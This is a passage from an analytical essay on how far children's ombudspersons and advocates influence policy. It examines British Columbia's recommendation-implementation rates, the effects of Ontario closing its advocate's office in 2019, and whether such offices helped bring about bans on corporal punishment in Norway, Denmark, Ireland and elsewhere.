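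The government's own account is more favourable. The B.C. Ministry of Children and Family Development's *Representative for Children and Youth (RCY) Reports* gives "highlights of actions taken". The Representative noted that the ministry had described "significant progress" on some recommendations where she and other independent officers had found only limited progress. She thought the ministry might be counting its effort and preparation, whereas she wanted changes that families could feel. The rate would probably have been higher if the ministry had judged its own progress.

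### The hardest recommendations

Ten years earlier, the same office had reported a much higher rate. The Representative for Children and Youth's first full count, *Not Fully Invested* (2014), covered 148 recommendations from 22 reports issued between 2008 and 2013. By the end of March 2014, public bodies had fully implemented 72 of the recommendations and made substantial progress on another 34. The office combined the two groups to report a rate of 72 percent, but the rate for full implementation alone was 49 percent.

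Here are the three Canadian counts under the same rules.

| Count | Fully implemented | Fully or substantially | Any progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland and Labrador, 2024 | 87% | No such category | Over 99% |
| British Columbia, 2014 | 49% | 72% | 84% |
| British Columbia, 2024 | 15% | 26% | 65% |

British Columbia's rate fell sharply whichever rule we use. The age of the recommendations can't explain this, because the oldest were about six years old in both counts and the newest were older in 2024. The office may have judged progress more strictly, since it redesigned its monitoring from 2017 and changed its definitions. The pandemic delayed some of the work. The office had also begun to recommend deeper changes that involved several ministries instead of one. We can't tell from the rates alone how much each of these mattered, or whether the government had become less willing to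 act.

In the 2014 count, whether the government carried out a recommendation depended heavily on what the office had asked for. Some groups in this table overlap.

| Type of recommendation in the 2014 count | Substantially or fully implemented |
|---|---|
| Addressed only to the children's ministry | 69 of 89 |
| To fill gaps in services | 7 of 15 |
| On how services are governed | 3 of 7 |
| Addressed to the government as a whole | 1 of 9 |

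The government had made no progress on seven of the nine recommendations addressed to it as a whole, which needed the most cooperation between ministries. It had fully implemented only one, which extended the office's own advocacy service to more children with neurodevelopmental conditions.

For example, the office had asked for a plan to reduce child poverty across the province. The government instead ran a pilot project in seven communities, with no new funding. By May 2014 the project had helped fewer than 75 families, while about 93,000 children in the province were poor.

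A rating of "no progress" in March 2014 doesn't mean that the government never acted. The office gave this rating even where the government had intentions or high-level plans, and some recommendations were recent, including four on youth mental health that had come out less than a year before. In April 2014, just after the cut-off, the ministries of health and children wrote that they would prepare an action plan.

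The overall rate shows little of this pattern. Without the nine recommendations to the whole government, which included some of the office's most important proposals, the rate would have risen only from 72 to 76 percent.

Two recommendations from 2009 illustrate the difference. In February the office recommended that every school name one staff member to oversee the education of pupils in care. The education ministry agreed within weeks, and by August 2012 the office considered the recommendation fully implemented. In September 2009 the office recommended special courts for domestic violence. A ministry refused in May 2010. The office repeated the recommendation in 2012 after another family tragedy, and in 2014 the government promised to "explore the development of a framework" for such courts.

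### Asking for less

An office can therefore raise the share of its recommendations that are carried out by making easier ones. For example, it might have ten proposals for new staff guidance, each with a 90 percent chance of success, and ten for new mental health services, each with a 20 percent chance. If it publishes all twenty, it can expect ministries to carry out about eleven, or 55 percent. If it drops the ten difficult ones, the expected rate rises to 90 percent, but children lose the two new services that publishing them would be expected to produce.

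An office could drift towards easy recommendations without meaning to, because staff who must publish a figure every year may come to prefer proposals that a ministry can finish in that time. In its 2014 count, British Columbia's office cited research finding that a focus on easy recommendations can draw attention away from underlying problems. The office seems to have avoided this, since it later moved towards harder recommendations and reported a much lower rate. But a low rate doesn't prove that an office's recommendations are ambitious, because ministries may also fail to carry out recommendations that are vague, impractical or wrong.

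Public bodies had completed 55 percent of the recommendations from the auditor general's 2021 audits, compared with 15 percent of the Representative's in 2024. We can't judge the Representative by this comparison, because the auditor general's figure includes eight recommendations about avalanche safety on highways, all of them complete. One department can usually do more about avalanches on its own than about the mental health of children in care.

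An office could reduce the problem by recording how difficult each recommendation is when publishing it, for example by noting how many ministries must act and whether they need a new law or more money. It could later report the share carried out at each level of difficulty. Readers would then notice if an office avoided hard recommendations, because it would have very few at the highest level.

The difficulty of carrying out a recommendation can also change. In April 2023 British Columbia's office published a report on children who go missing from care and set a six-month deadline for six of its nine recommendations because of the immediate danger. Within that time, there was substantial progress on three of the six, and work on the other three was under way. The Representative credited the minister's commitment and pressure from the legislature and the public. The deadline may also have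 helped, although she had probably chosen actions that ministries could take quickly.

### Progress that went backwards

A single count also does not show reversals. In December 2018 the office published a report on a boy with special needs whom police had found alone, distressed and severely underweight. The report made eleven recommendations, which the office has assessed repeatedly. The Representative for Children and Youth's *Alone and Afraid* (2024) gives the ratings from the first four assessments, the last of which used evidence that ministries supplied in February 2023.

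None of the eleven was complete after four rounds. Two had made substantial progress, eight had made some and one had made none.

Two ratings fell in the third round. The office had asked three ministries to share information and give each child one coordinator for all services. It rated this recommendation "some progress" while the ministries were planning a joint system, then lowered the rating to "no progress" when the children's ministry stopped pursuing one. Another recommendation, for a plan to identify and help young children with signs of developmental delay, fell from "substantial progress" in the second round to "some progress" because the work had stalled. In late 2022 the government also paused a wider reform of disability services on which several of the other recommendations depended.

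The ratings could also be generous. The office had asked for all child protection workers to complete training on children with special needs by April 2020. By the fourth round only 212, about 20 percent, had done so, but the rating was "substantial progress" because the course existed and had become mandatory.

Another recommendation was to cut the wait for an autism assessment to three months by September 2021. The median wait in March 2023 was 21 months, and 8,453 children were waiting, almost twice as many as four years earlier. The office still recorded "some progress" because the health ministry had trained more specialists and tried out faster assessments. The rating had some basis in results, since the recommendation also covered assessments for other complex developmental conditions, where the waiting list had shrunk by 42 percent. But it mainly reflected what the ministry had done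 rather than how long children waited for an autism assessment.

A recommendation can also lead to a new programme that leaves some young people worse off. In 2020 the office called for steadier support for young adults leaving care, and the government responded with a programme for people aged 14 to 27. Much of the programme's design came from the office's recommendations, according to the Representative for Children and Youth's *Annual Report 2024/25 and Service Plan 2025/26 to 2027/28* (2026). But many of the 1,063 young people moving to it from an older scheme faced a large cut in their monthly income.

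The office found the problem because young people were asking its advocates for help. The ministry checked who might be at risk and found fewer than ten people. After the office objected that this check had left out large groups, the ministry reviewed 164 cases. This is good evidence that following up a recommendation can matter as much as making it.

### Two years after "Don't Look Away"

The office's largest recent effort began after relatives whom the authorities had approved as carers for Colby, an 11-year-old boy, killed him. The office's report *Don't Look Away*, published in July 2024, made more than 60 recommendations and called for the whole child welfare system to change. Some recommendations were meant to take effect within six to twelve months, and the wider reform over ten years.

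The government accepted the findings on the day of publication and promised a new direction. A year later, the Representative for Children and Youth reported that the ministry's workers were seeing over 90 percent of young people within the 90 days its policy requires. This was a change in practice, though a visit every three months doesn't guarantee that a child is safe.

The next assessment, the Representative for Children and Youth's *Don't Look Away Two Years Later* (2026), was less encouraging, finding that work had begun on only about a third of the recommendations meant for quick results. Besides the ministry's own account, the office drew on over 11,000 documents obtained through 48 requests for information, thousands of injury reports, and the experience of its own advocates.

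*Progress underway but siloed systems, lack of early intervention services*, the Representative for Children and Youth's press release for that assessment, lists the main recommendations that the government had completed, including a child well-being plan for the whole government and a workforce plan for the ministry. The office had asked for both, so it was right to count them. But the well-being plan states that it doesn't "replace or interfere with" the plans of individual ministries, which makes it less likely to overcome the divisions that had blocked earlier recommendations.

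The workforce plan had not yet increased the number of child protection workers, which had fallen by 76, or 7 percent, since March 2024. The number of support staff had risen by 4.7 percent. In July 2025 the ministry had told The Tyee (2025), a news site, that its workforce had grown by almost 20 percent. Both claims could be true if the ministry counted other staff or started from an earlier date. The office's 7 percent figure is more relevant to its recommendation, which was about front-line staff.

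Help for relatives who care for children was also slow, though Colby's death had made it an obvious concern. About 5,700 children were living in arrangements outside their parents' homes, and the ministry didn't expect to finish its review of care by relatives until 2027.

The office also pointed out that reports of children injured or killed while receiving services had risen from 6,437 in 2023/24 to 7,371 in 2025/26. Social workers who visit more often will discover more injuries, and the office itself expects better contact to reveal more unmet need, so the rise doesn't show that children were in more danger. A change in reporting also raised the figures in 2011, when the number of critical injury reports went from 110 to 369 in a year. The ministry had changed its practice after the office complained that it wasn't reporting every injury it should.

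Future rates will be hard to compare with past ones. After *Don't Look Away*, the office began working with the government to "streamline" its recommendations. This may help ministries concentrate on what matters most, but if the office merges or drops old recommendations, the rate could change without any change in services.

### What eleven advocates had in common

Hunter looked more broadly for features that help an advocate influence law, policy and practice. The study covered all eleven provincial and territorial offices, including Ontario's, which the province later closed. Hunter reviewed public documents and interviewed contacts in the offices, members of the legislative committees that oversee them, and other experts.

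Hunter concluded that a comprehensive law and enough money allow an office to use the full range of methods. Skilful use of the media puts pressure on governments, and young people who have been in care can argue persuasively for change. Government agencies are more willing to take advice from an office when they have a good relationship with it. Hunter suggested more tentatively that strategic plans may help an office set goals and track changes.

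These conclusions are plausible, but interviews can't establish that the features caused the success. The three groups also didn't include the officials and ministers who decide whether to act on a recommendation, which is much the same gap as in the Welsh and Croatian evaluations. With only eleven offices, which differ in their laws, budgets and governments, it would also be difficult to isolate the effect of any one feature. Implementation rates wouldn't solve this problem unless the offices agreed on how to calculate them.

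Some of the advice may conflict in practice, because a ministry may cooperate less with an advocate who has criticised it on television. British Columbia's office has tried both public criticism and cooperation, but it mostly attributes its obstacles to the government's staff shortages, weak support from leaders and lack of a good way for ministries to work together.

In its 2014 count, the office reported that the children's ministry had largely disregarded it from 2008 to 2011. After a new minister and deputy minister took over, the ministry reviewed the office's earlier reports and became much more responsive. The same advocate held the post throughout, so the improvement probably came more from the change at the ministry than from anything she did differently.

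## Ontario after its office was closed

Ontario closed its child advocate's office in 2019. The closure offers some evidence of what a government would do without an advocate, which implementation rates can't show. The province had appointed Canada's first child advocate in 1978, and from 2007 the Provincial Advocate for Children and Youth was an independent officer of its legislature.

The government announced the closure on 15 November 2018. Irwin Elman, the advocate since 2008, said in *Statement from Irwin Elman on the repeal of the Provincial Advocate* (2018) that he learned of it from the media that morning. Three weeks later, the legislature passed the law closing the office. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Canada* (2018) reported that the same law ended the independent posts of the French language and environmental commissioners.

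On 1 May 2019 the advocate's investigations moved to Paul Dubé, Ontario's general ombudsman, who handles complaints about public bodies. The children's ministry was to coordinate advocacy. Insauga's *Here's What's Happening with Child Protection Policy in Ontario* reports that the minister promised "advocacy tables" with direct access to decision-makers. She would appoint three chairs, who would report to her ministry. This arrangement might get young people heard sooner than an outside office could, but the chairs would be badly placed to criticise the ministry in public.

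Some of the bodies that the advocate had investigated and criticized regretted the closure. The head of the association of children's aid societies, which run child protection in Ontario, said the office had played "a vital role" and that vulnerable children still needed someone to listen to them and give them a platform (OACAS, 2018).

### What moved and what ended

Ontario's *Provincial Advocate for Children and Youth Act, 2007* defined advocacy as promoting the views and preferences of children and youth. The power to investigate was added in 2016, and the Act barred investigators from doing advocacy at the same time. This separation made it fairly easy to move the investigative function and drop the advocacy.

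| Work of the advocate's office | What happened in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Investigating children's aid societies and residential care | Moved to the ombudsman |
| Taking a child's side in a dispute | Ended; the ombudsman considers complaints impartially |
| Running projects in which young people pressed for change | Ended within the office |
| Teaching children about their rights | Ended as a legal function, though the ombudsman's staff give talks |
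| Applying the Convention on the Rights of the Child | Ended as a legal duty, though the ombudsman says the treaty guides his work |
| Receiving notices of deaths and serious injuries | Missing from the 2018 law, but a regulation restored it |

The reform widened the scope of investigations in one respect. The advocate could investigate a residential home only if a children's aid society had placed the child there, whereas the ombudsman can also investigate youth custody.

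Northern Ontario lost more than the rest of the province because the advocate's office in Thunder Bay was also to close. In Ombudsman Ontario's *Ombudsman releases first plans for new child and youth mandate* (2019), Dubé said he would wind down that office but would consult northern and Indigenous communities about access to his services. Indigenous people made up 4.1 percent of the population but 30 percent of the child welfare caseload, according to Indigenous Watchdog's *Letter from the Provincial Advocate for Children* (2019).

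The French language commissioner's office fared better than the child advocate's. The law transferred the office's functions directly and kept a commissioner with the rank of deputy ombudsman, so Dubé expected few immediate changes. Votes may explain the difference, since French-speaking adults can vote and children can't, but this one law doesn't prove it.

In the Ontario Child Advocate's *Report to the Legislature 2018–19* (2019), dated 29 March, Elman warned in particular that nobody would have to tell the ombudsman when a child in residential care died or suffered serious harm. Three weeks later, the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 80/19* (2019) required children's aid societies and residential homes to notify the ombudsman in these cases. The regulation took effect on 1 May, so the gap he had warned about never occurred. Ombudsman Ontario uses the notices to follow up with injured young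 people, look for wider problems and open investigations.

### What a closure can show

If a children's ombudsperson makes a difference, something should get worse or stop when the office closes. A closure also partly supplies the missing baseline, because the office leaves records from before it closed.

But it has its own weakness, because a government that closes an advocate's office may also care less about the issues the advocate worked on. Services for children might then have deteriorated even if the office had stayed open.

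Comparing Ontario with provinces that kept their advocates could help to separate these effects, but the main study of the closure didn't attempt this.

### Nine interviews

That study is Hocking's master's thesis, *A Case Study of Child and Youth Advocacy in Ontario* (2025). She invited 24 people and interviewed nine of them for about an hour each. Two, including Elman, had worked in the advocate's office, and two had experience in a children's aid society. Others came from UNICEF Canada and smaller organisations. She also read the laws governing both offices, four of the offices' investigation reports and seven media reports.

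All nine said that advocacy had changed significantly. There was less of it, and what remained was more fragmented. Small groups and families had taken over some of the work with little money, and the groups competed with each other for funding. People in other organisations could also no longer consult the office about what young people were saying.

Several interviewees thought children would find the ombudsman harder to approach. One said that no 15-year-old would call an office with that name, adding, "If I can't spell it, I'm not googling it." The same person said that the advocate's staff used to fly north and drive to wherever a child was, while the ombudsman took cases by phone. Hocking contacted the ombudsman's children and youth unit several times, but its staff declined to take part or didn't reply, so she couldn't check this with them.

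One interviewee, Cheyanne Ratnam, who works with people who have been in care, thought that the ombudsman had taken over one-to-one help largely unchanged and that his office did it well. Another praised the ombudsman's strong investigative powers and attention to procedure. These remarks are somewhat more credible because most of the interviewees wanted the old office back or advocacy restored in law.

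The finding that advocacy declined is believable, but it is weak evidence about influence. The law had abolished the province's official advocacy, so people in the field could be expected to notice less of it. On the six steps of influence, Hocking has good evidence that the office's activity fell but almost none on whether ministers accepted fewer recommendations, practice changed, or children were worse off.

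Hocking's choice of interviewees adds to the problem. Elman, who had lost his job, acknowledged his interest when he recommended reinstating the office. Nobody under 18 took part, although Hocking invited young people from the advocate's projects. She didn't seek out children whom the ombudsman had helped. One interviewee had worked for the ombudsman, but not in the unit that deals with children.

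### Fewer reports, and different ones

The number of published reports is a check on these opinions. Hocking found that the ombudsman published four investigation reports in five years, while the advocate published three in 2019 alone. She cautions that the advocate may have published more, because its surviving website is an unofficial archive.

The comparison probably exaggerates the fall. The 2018 law required the advocate to resolve outstanding matters as quickly as possible, which gave the office a reason to publish reports in its last four months that it might otherwise have published later. Hocking gives no count for the earlier years. If those three reports were the office's only ones since it gained investigative powers in March 2016, it published about one a year, hardly more than the ombudsman, but if it had published three every year, the decline was steep.

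The kind of report changed more clearly. In its last full year, the advocate's office listed six reports and toolkits, most of them produced with young people. One concerned Black youth in care, and two came from Feathers of Hope, a project for First Nations youth that has since become a charity. The office also listed systemic reviews of residential care providers and of special classrooms. Hocking found no youth-led projects at the ombudsman's office and no reports written in partnership with young people.

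She also thinks the ombudsman's investigations make less use of children's own views than the advocate's did. She contrasts his 2022 report on a boy called Brandon, which mostly sets out the facts in order, with the advocate's report on an Indigenous child called Alex. But Alex had declined to take part, and the advocate's investigators took Alex's views from a caseworker's notes. Two reports are also too few to establish a difference between the offices.

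The ombudsman has still done some systemic work. For example, he made nine proposals to the government's five-year review of the main child welfare law. To compare the two offices' influence, a researcher would have to check which of these proposals and the advocate's earlier ones became law.

### The ombudsman's case

In 2019 Dubé described an ombudsman as an impartial investigator "who advocates for fairness and good governance, but not for individuals", and he never claimed that his office would be a substitute advocate. He considered impartiality a strength, and said public bodies had "overwhelmingly accepted" his recommendations. A ministry may find it harder to dismiss a finding from someone who hasn't taken the child's side from the start.

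The Ombudsman's claim about acceptance of his recommendations is self-reported. It covers more than 1,000 public bodies, from universities to town councils, and most of the recommendations had nothing to do with children.

Ontario's ombudsman set up a separate unit for children, which included investigators from the advocate's team. In 2023–24 the unit gave more than sixty presentations to young people in care, people who work with them, and others in the field. Four teams reach out to particular groups, such as Black and Indigenous children. In one case that Hocking cites, a mother complained that a worker was mistreating her son in a group home. The office contacted the boy immediately and alerted the local children's aid society, which led to an investigation. The boy later reported that he had no further concerns.

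It is reasonable to worry that the ombudsman's other work will leave him too little time for children's matters. The advocate's office took about 2,500 calls in its last year, while the ombudsman was already receiving more than 20,000 complaints annually. If all those calls had gone to him, they would have made up only about one in nine of the matters he received. A general ombudsman can protect resources for children's matters with a separate unit and budget, but he must still divide his own attention.

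### Why figures on harm could mislead

Counting how many children came to harm would avoid relying on either office's account, but Hocking's figures don't show whether deaths rose after the closure. She cites 354 deaths from 2020 to 2022 among children whose child protection files were open or had recently closed, and gives no matching figure for the years before the closure.

She also discusses the killing of a fifteen-year-old boy by another resident of a for-profit foster home, and notes that the ombudsman published no investigation. The killing took place in February 2019, when the advocate's office was still open, so the closure can't have caused it.

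Changes in reporting rules make longer comparisons difficult. Until 2016 the advocate had to rely on the news to learn of deaths and serious injuries, according to the Ontario NDP (2015), the opposition party whose member proposed a duty to report them. The office received 10,552 notices between 2016 and 2019, but this is not evidence that children became less safe in 2016.

The rules changed again in 2019. Under the *Provincial Advocate for Children and Youth Amendment Act, 2015*, agencies had to report harm to a child if the child or the child's family had used a children's aid society within the past year. The 2019 regulation mentions only the child. If, for example, 15 of every 100 earlier notices concerned children whose families alone had used a society, this change could have reduced the number of notices by 15 percent without any child being safer.

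Losing an advocate could also hide harm by reducing complaints. Suppose 1,000 children are mistreated in a year and 10 percent of them call the advocate. After the office closes, 1,200 are mistreated, but only 5 percent complain because fewer know whom to call. Complaints would fall from 100 to 60, which would make the closure look beneficial even though mistreatment had risen by a fifth.

Covid-19 began disrupting schools, home visits and children's services less than a year after the transfer, while the new unit was still establishing itself. *New Ontario law to bolster child and family services* (So, 2026) reports that the number of Ontario children in care also fell by more than 20 percent in about a decade. That decline would tend to reduce complaints and injuries in care regardless of who provided oversight. Rates per child and comparisons with other provinces would help with both problems,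 but they wouldn't reveal cases that nobody reported.

Even a careful comparison would measure the effect of replacing an advocate with an ombudsman, not the effect of having neither. If it found no difference, that would not show whether either one was useful.

### How easily an office can disappear

The 2007 Act protected the advocate from retaliation by a minister. The government could dismiss the advocate during a term only for cause and at the legislature's request, and it couldn't cut the advocate's salary without the legislature's recommendation. These protections ended when a majority of the legislature repealed the Act.

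The law that closed the office gave the ombudsman stronger protection against removal. Under the Government of Ontario's *Ombudsman Act* (1990), as amended in 2018, two-thirds of the legislature must now vote to remove him, though an ordinary majority could repeal that rule too.

Public criticism is risky for any office that a government can abolish, and England's commissioner had also faced possible abolition in 2010. But Ontario removed two other independent officers at the same time as Elman, so the closure may have had little to do with his work and isn't good evidence that his office had been either too effective or useless.

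Calls to bring the office back began immediately. The Ontario NDP asked the government to reverse the decision, and in 2022 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child urged Canada to restore the office with its full previous mandate. One of Hocking's interviewees agreed but doubted that any government would pay for it again, and suggested adding advocacy to the ombudsman's role. Elman similarly proposed, as a fallback, a deputy ombudsman for children with powers set out in law.

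The government has instead built on the new arrangement. A bill described in the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *43rd Parliament, 1st Session* (2024) reinforced the duty of children's aid societies and residential homes to explain the ombudsman's role to children. In November 2026, the government introduced another child welfare bill. The measures that So lists include financial experts on the societies' boards and risk assessments for human trafficking, but not an independent advocate.

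## Bans on corporal punishment with and without an ombudsperson

Governments rarely close a children's ombudsperson's office, so there are few cases like Ontario's to study. Another way to look for an office's effect is to compare when countries with and without one adopted a reform that many offices wanted. A full legal ban on hitting children suits this comparison because it has a date, unlike most of what these offices try to achieve. Ombudspersons in several countries have campaigned for a ban, and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child has recommended one ever since it began examining states' reports.

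A full ban on corporal punishment covers schools, care homes and the family home, where it is usually banned last. Some parliaments write a prohibition into family law. Others abolish a defence, such as "reasonable punishment", that parents prosecuted for hitting a child could otherwise use. End Corporal Punishment, a campaign that tracks these laws, calculates that 15 percent of the world's children have full legal protection and counts 105 governments that are not committed to reform.

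### Which came first

| Order | Country | Office opened | Full ban passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban first | Sweden | 1993 | 1979 |
| Ban first | Finland | 2005 | 1983 |
| Ban first | Netherlands | 2011 | 2007 |
| Office first | Norway | 1981 | 1987 |
| Office first | New Zealand | 1989 | 2007 |
| Office first | Denmark | 1994 | 1997 |
| Office first | Wales | 2001 | 2020 |
| Office first | Scotland | 2004 | 2019 |
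| Office first | Ireland | 2004 | 2015 |
| Office without ban | Northern Ireland | 2003 | None |
| Office without ban | England | 2005 | None |

Some of these laws took effect later than they passed: Finland's in 1984, Scotland's in 2020 and Wales's in 2022.

Countries can ban corporal punishment without a children's ombudsperson. Sweden passed its ban 14 years before its office opened, and Finland 22 years before. Germany had no national office when it passed its ban in 2000. Having an office doesn't guarantee a ban either. England and Northern Ireland have each had one for more than twenty years, and neither has a full ban.

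An office could still make a ban more likely, even if some countries with an office have no ban and some without one do. To test this, a researcher would need to compare all the countries that have an office with all those that don't, not just the eleven examples in the table.

We also can't tell from the table whether offices lead to earlier bans. In the six countries where the office came first, the ban followed after 12 years on average. Including the two places that have an office but still no ban, counting the years since their offices opened, raises the average to 14.5, and it will keep rising until both pass one. We would also need to know how long similar countries without an office took, but they have no opening date to count from.

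### Norway, where the ban has several dates

Norway looks like the best case for an effect because it had the world's first children's ombudsperson and one of the earliest bans, but the date of its ban is open to argument. According to End Corporal Punishment's *Country Report for Norway* (2019), parliament limited parents to "moderate" physical punishment in 1891 and repealed that law in 1972. The repeal removed parents' right to punish children physically but didn't clearly prohibit the practice. The 1987 law said that a child must not be exposed to violence. If 1972 counts as the ban, Norway moves to the "ban first" group, because the ban then came nine years before the ombudsperson's office.

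Målfrid Grude Flekkøy was the ombudsman from 1981 to 1989. Ending physical punishment was one of her main goals, according to CRIN's *World's first children's ombudsperson dies, aged 76*. In *Child Advocacy in Norway* (1989), she listed the new law among the office's achievements.

In *A Champion for Children*, Hjermann (2020), a later ombudsman, says he thinks the ban became possible because the ombudsman at the time didn't need people's votes. She could keep raising the subject even though people were furious that anyone would interfere with their right to discipline their children. In his account, politicians could safely follow once she and various scholars had won over enough of the public.

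This is plausible, but Hjermann took office 17 years after the ban and gives no opinion polls from before or after the campaign. The office also had less than six years before the ban to change people's minds. But his article also describes a campaign by two Norwegian ombudsmen who argued that boys should not be circumcised before they are 16 and can consent. They were fiercely criticized, and the practice is still legal.

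A 1989 review by Per Miljeteig-Olssen, written at the request of the ministry responsible for the office, is more cautious. *Barneombud og barndom i Norge* (Norges offentlige utredninger, 1995), the official evaluation of the office, summarizes it. Miljeteig-Olssen singled out the ban as something the office had worked hard for, but he noted that the office seldom learned how the matters it took up had ended, which made it difficult to say how its initiatives had been effective.

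Miljeteig-Olssen named three campaigns that had produced no concrete result, including one for a separate ministry for children's interests. By 1995 Norway had a Ministry of Children and Family Affairs, but the evaluation committee didn't credit the ombudsman with this and described the ministry as one sign of a growing interest in children across Norwegian society. Among the office's efforts to improve children's legal position, the committee singled out those for refugees, pupils and children in institutions, but not the ban on corporal punishment.

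The Convention on the Rights of the Child and its Committee can't explain Norway's 1987 law, because both came later. It is harder to rule out the influence of Sweden and Finland, which had both just legislated, or of Norway's own 1972 law. Parliament had already decided then that parents had no right to hit their children, and the 1987 law made that decision clearer. The ombudsperson's office probably helped, but it was pushing for a fairly small legal change in a region already favourable to such laws.

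Norway's ombudsman's office had to push again after the Supreme Court stated in 2005 that parents could lightly smack a child as part of its upbringing without committing a crime. The office was among those who complained that this left the law unclear. Four members of parliament then proposed an explicit ban. According to Stortinget's *Innst. O. nr. 30 (2007-2008)*, the report of the parliamentary committee on family affairs, every party on the committee except the Progress Party wanted the government to prepare an amendment along these lines. The Progress Party's members said they had noticed no public debate about the ruling outside the tabloids and similar media, and objected to treating light smacks like serious violence. The amendment followed in 2010, but it can't be credited to the office alone, since others also criticized the ruling and the four members proposed the ban.

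### Denmark's borrowed wording

Denmark's Children's Council is a board rather than a single ombudsperson, but its role is much the same. The evidence for its influence comes from the text of the bill.

In April 1997 four members of the Socialist People's Party introduced a bill in the Danish parliament to abolish parents' right to hit their children. According to the sponsors' notes in Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om forældremyndighed og samvær* (1997), the wording was copied verbatim from a proposal that the Council and Save the Children had sent to parliament in 1995. The Council had also held a hearing in April 1996 and started a campaign with Save the Children in January 1997. Parliament passed the ban that year.

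This is strong evidence that the Council contributed, and better than anything in the Norwegian case, because anyone can compare the texts. It is much weaker evidence that Denmark would have had no ban without the Council. Save the Children was an equal partner in the proposal and could have sent it alone. The same party had introduced a similar bill in spring 1996. The idea was also much older than the Council. The Left Socialists, a small party, first proposed abolishing the right in January 1982, according to Folketinget's *Børns beskyttelse mod vold*, and later proposed it again.

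Public opinion had changed in the meantime. In a 1984 Folketinget debate, one speaker pointed out that few Danes wanted a law on the subject. According to the notes to the 1997 bill, 26 percent of the population opposed physical punishment in both 1980 and 1984, but 57 percent did in January 1997. The Council existed for less than three of the 13 years between the last two polls, and its joint campaign began in the same month as the last one, so the Council can't have caused much of the change. In 1995 the UN Committee had also urged Denmark to do more to stop violence against children, including at home.

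The Council may have mattered most because it had already agreed on wording for the ban with a large charity. In 1996 the justice minister and several parties' spokespeople had shown cautious sympathy for a ban but worried about how to draft it and how it would work. Some feared that parents would break the law by scolding children or taking them firmly by the arm. The agreed wording could have reassured them, although several pages of the notes to the bill also address these objections. Checking this would require asking those who hesitated in 1996 why they voted as they did a year later.

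### Ireland and the European complaints

European legal complaints were more important in Ireland. Some organisations can complain to the European Committee of Social Rights, which decides whether a country has broken the European Social Charter, a treaty on social rights. These decisions embarrass governments but don't force them to act, so the Committee's power is fairly similar to an ombudsperson's.

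In 2004 the European Committee of Social Rights upheld a complaint that Irish law failed to protect children from corporal punishment. Ireland's ombudsman for children opened her office that year and later supported a ban. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child repeated its own recommendation for a ban in 2006, but the law did not change.

The charity APPROACH brought a new complaint in 2013, and the European Committee's second decision against Ireland became public in May 2015. That autumn Jillian van Turnhout, a senator who had led a coalition of children's charities, proposed an amendment to a government bill on child protection that would abolish the defence of "reasonable chastisement". The government agreed, and the defence ended in December.

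For about eleven years, Ireland had an ombudsman, an adverse European decision and criticism from UN experts, but no ban. The second European decision and the senator's amendment came just before the ban, so they are more likely to have triggered it. The ombudsman's earlier work may have helped, but the dates don't show how much.

These causes also overlap. Ombudspersons and campaigners both report to the UN Committee. The *Evaluation of the Global Initiative to End All Corporal Punishment of Children* (2015) lists briefing the Committee as part of that campaign group's work. If an ombudsperson tells the Committee that the law still lets parents hit their children, and the Committee then criticises the government, some of the Committee's influence is due to the ombudsperson. A researcher who treated UN pressure only as a rival explanation would underestimate the office's effect.

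Individual legislators proposed the bans in New Zealand and Scotland, as in Denmark. Sue Bradford, a Green member of New Zealand's parliament, introduced the bill that became law in 2007, and John Finnie, a Green member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced the one that passed in 2019. An ombudsperson can't introduce a bill, so their campaign for a ban can succeed only if a legislator or minister introduces one.

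### England in 2026

In England, parents can still use the defence of reasonable punishment. In *Equal protection from assault for children* (Children's Commissioner, 2025), the children's commissioner asked parliament to end it through the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill. Members of several parties proposed an amendment to do this, but the government rejected it in February 2025, according to Humanists UK's *No ban on hitting children until at least 2026 says UK* (2025). Ministers preferred to wait for an assessment of the Welsh ban at the end of that year.

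Once the assessment was available, supporters in the House of Lords proposed a weaker amendment that would only have required ministers to publish a response to the Welsh review, according to Humanists UK's *Peers press UK Government to act on smacking ban in England* (2026). Parallel Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate* (2026) records one of the amendment's supporters telling the Lords that professionals in Wales now had greater clarity and confidence in handling such cases. This amendment also failed, and the bill became law in spring 2026 with the defence intact.

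In March the children's minister, Josh MacAlister, said in a written answer that the government had no plans to remove the defence "at this time" (Parallel Parliament, *Children*, 2026). In the Lords on 16 June, another minister said that changing the law was "not our priority" and that support for parents and better social care would do more to protect children (Westminster Brief, *Children*, 2026). She also argued that the Welsh review covered how the law had been put into practice rather than what it had achieved. That is a fair point about the evidence, but the government had given the review as its reason for waiting.

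Northern Ireland is in a similar position. Its commissioner was still arguing for a ban in NICCY's *Closing the Legal Gap* (2025). An attempt to remove the defence also failed there, according to *NI successfully avoids proposed smacking ban* by The Christian Institute, which opposes the change.

England has no ban, although it has had nearly all the conditions that might explain the bans elsewhere: a commissioner in favour, a coalition of charities and medical bodies, sympathetic legislators, criticism from UN experts and neighbours that have already legislated. Wales had much the same conditions, but its government introduced a ban. The comparison suggests that the government's attitude mattered more than whether the country had a commissioner.

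### The common cause problem

Comparing countries with and without an ombudsperson can also mislead, because governments that care about children's rights tend both to create the office and to ban corporal punishment. With this common cause, the two would often occur in the same countries even if ombudspersons had no effect on the law.

Suppose there are 100 countries, half of which have sympathetic governments. Of the 50 sympathetic governments, 40 create an office, while only 10 of the other 50 do. Suppose 80 percent of the sympathetic governments and 20 percent of the others ban corporal punishment, whether or not they have an office.

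| | Bans where there is an office | Bans where there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic governments | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 |
| Other governments | 2 of 10 | 8 of 40 |
| All countries | 34 of 50 | 16 of 50 |

Countries with an office would be more than twice as likely to have a ban, 68 percent against 32 percent, even though the offices had no effect. A researcher who could compare sympathetic governments only with each other would find the same rate of bans with and without an office. But nobody has a direct measure of sympathy, and formal tests of rival causes need much more data than a list of dates.

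Norway fits this pattern. According to Norges offentlige utredninger, the Labour Party led the push to create the office, and the UN's International Year of the Child in 1979 helped the proposal win a majority. The larger division of parliament passed the law by only 46 votes to 41, with the main centre-right parties opposed. Labour lost power later in 1981, returned in 1986 and was in government when parliament passed the ban in 1987. The six-year gap between the office and the ban may therefore reflect elections more than the time an ombudsman needs to persuade people. But Labour's return does not fully explain the timing, because the parties had disagreed about the office rather than about the importance of children's interests.

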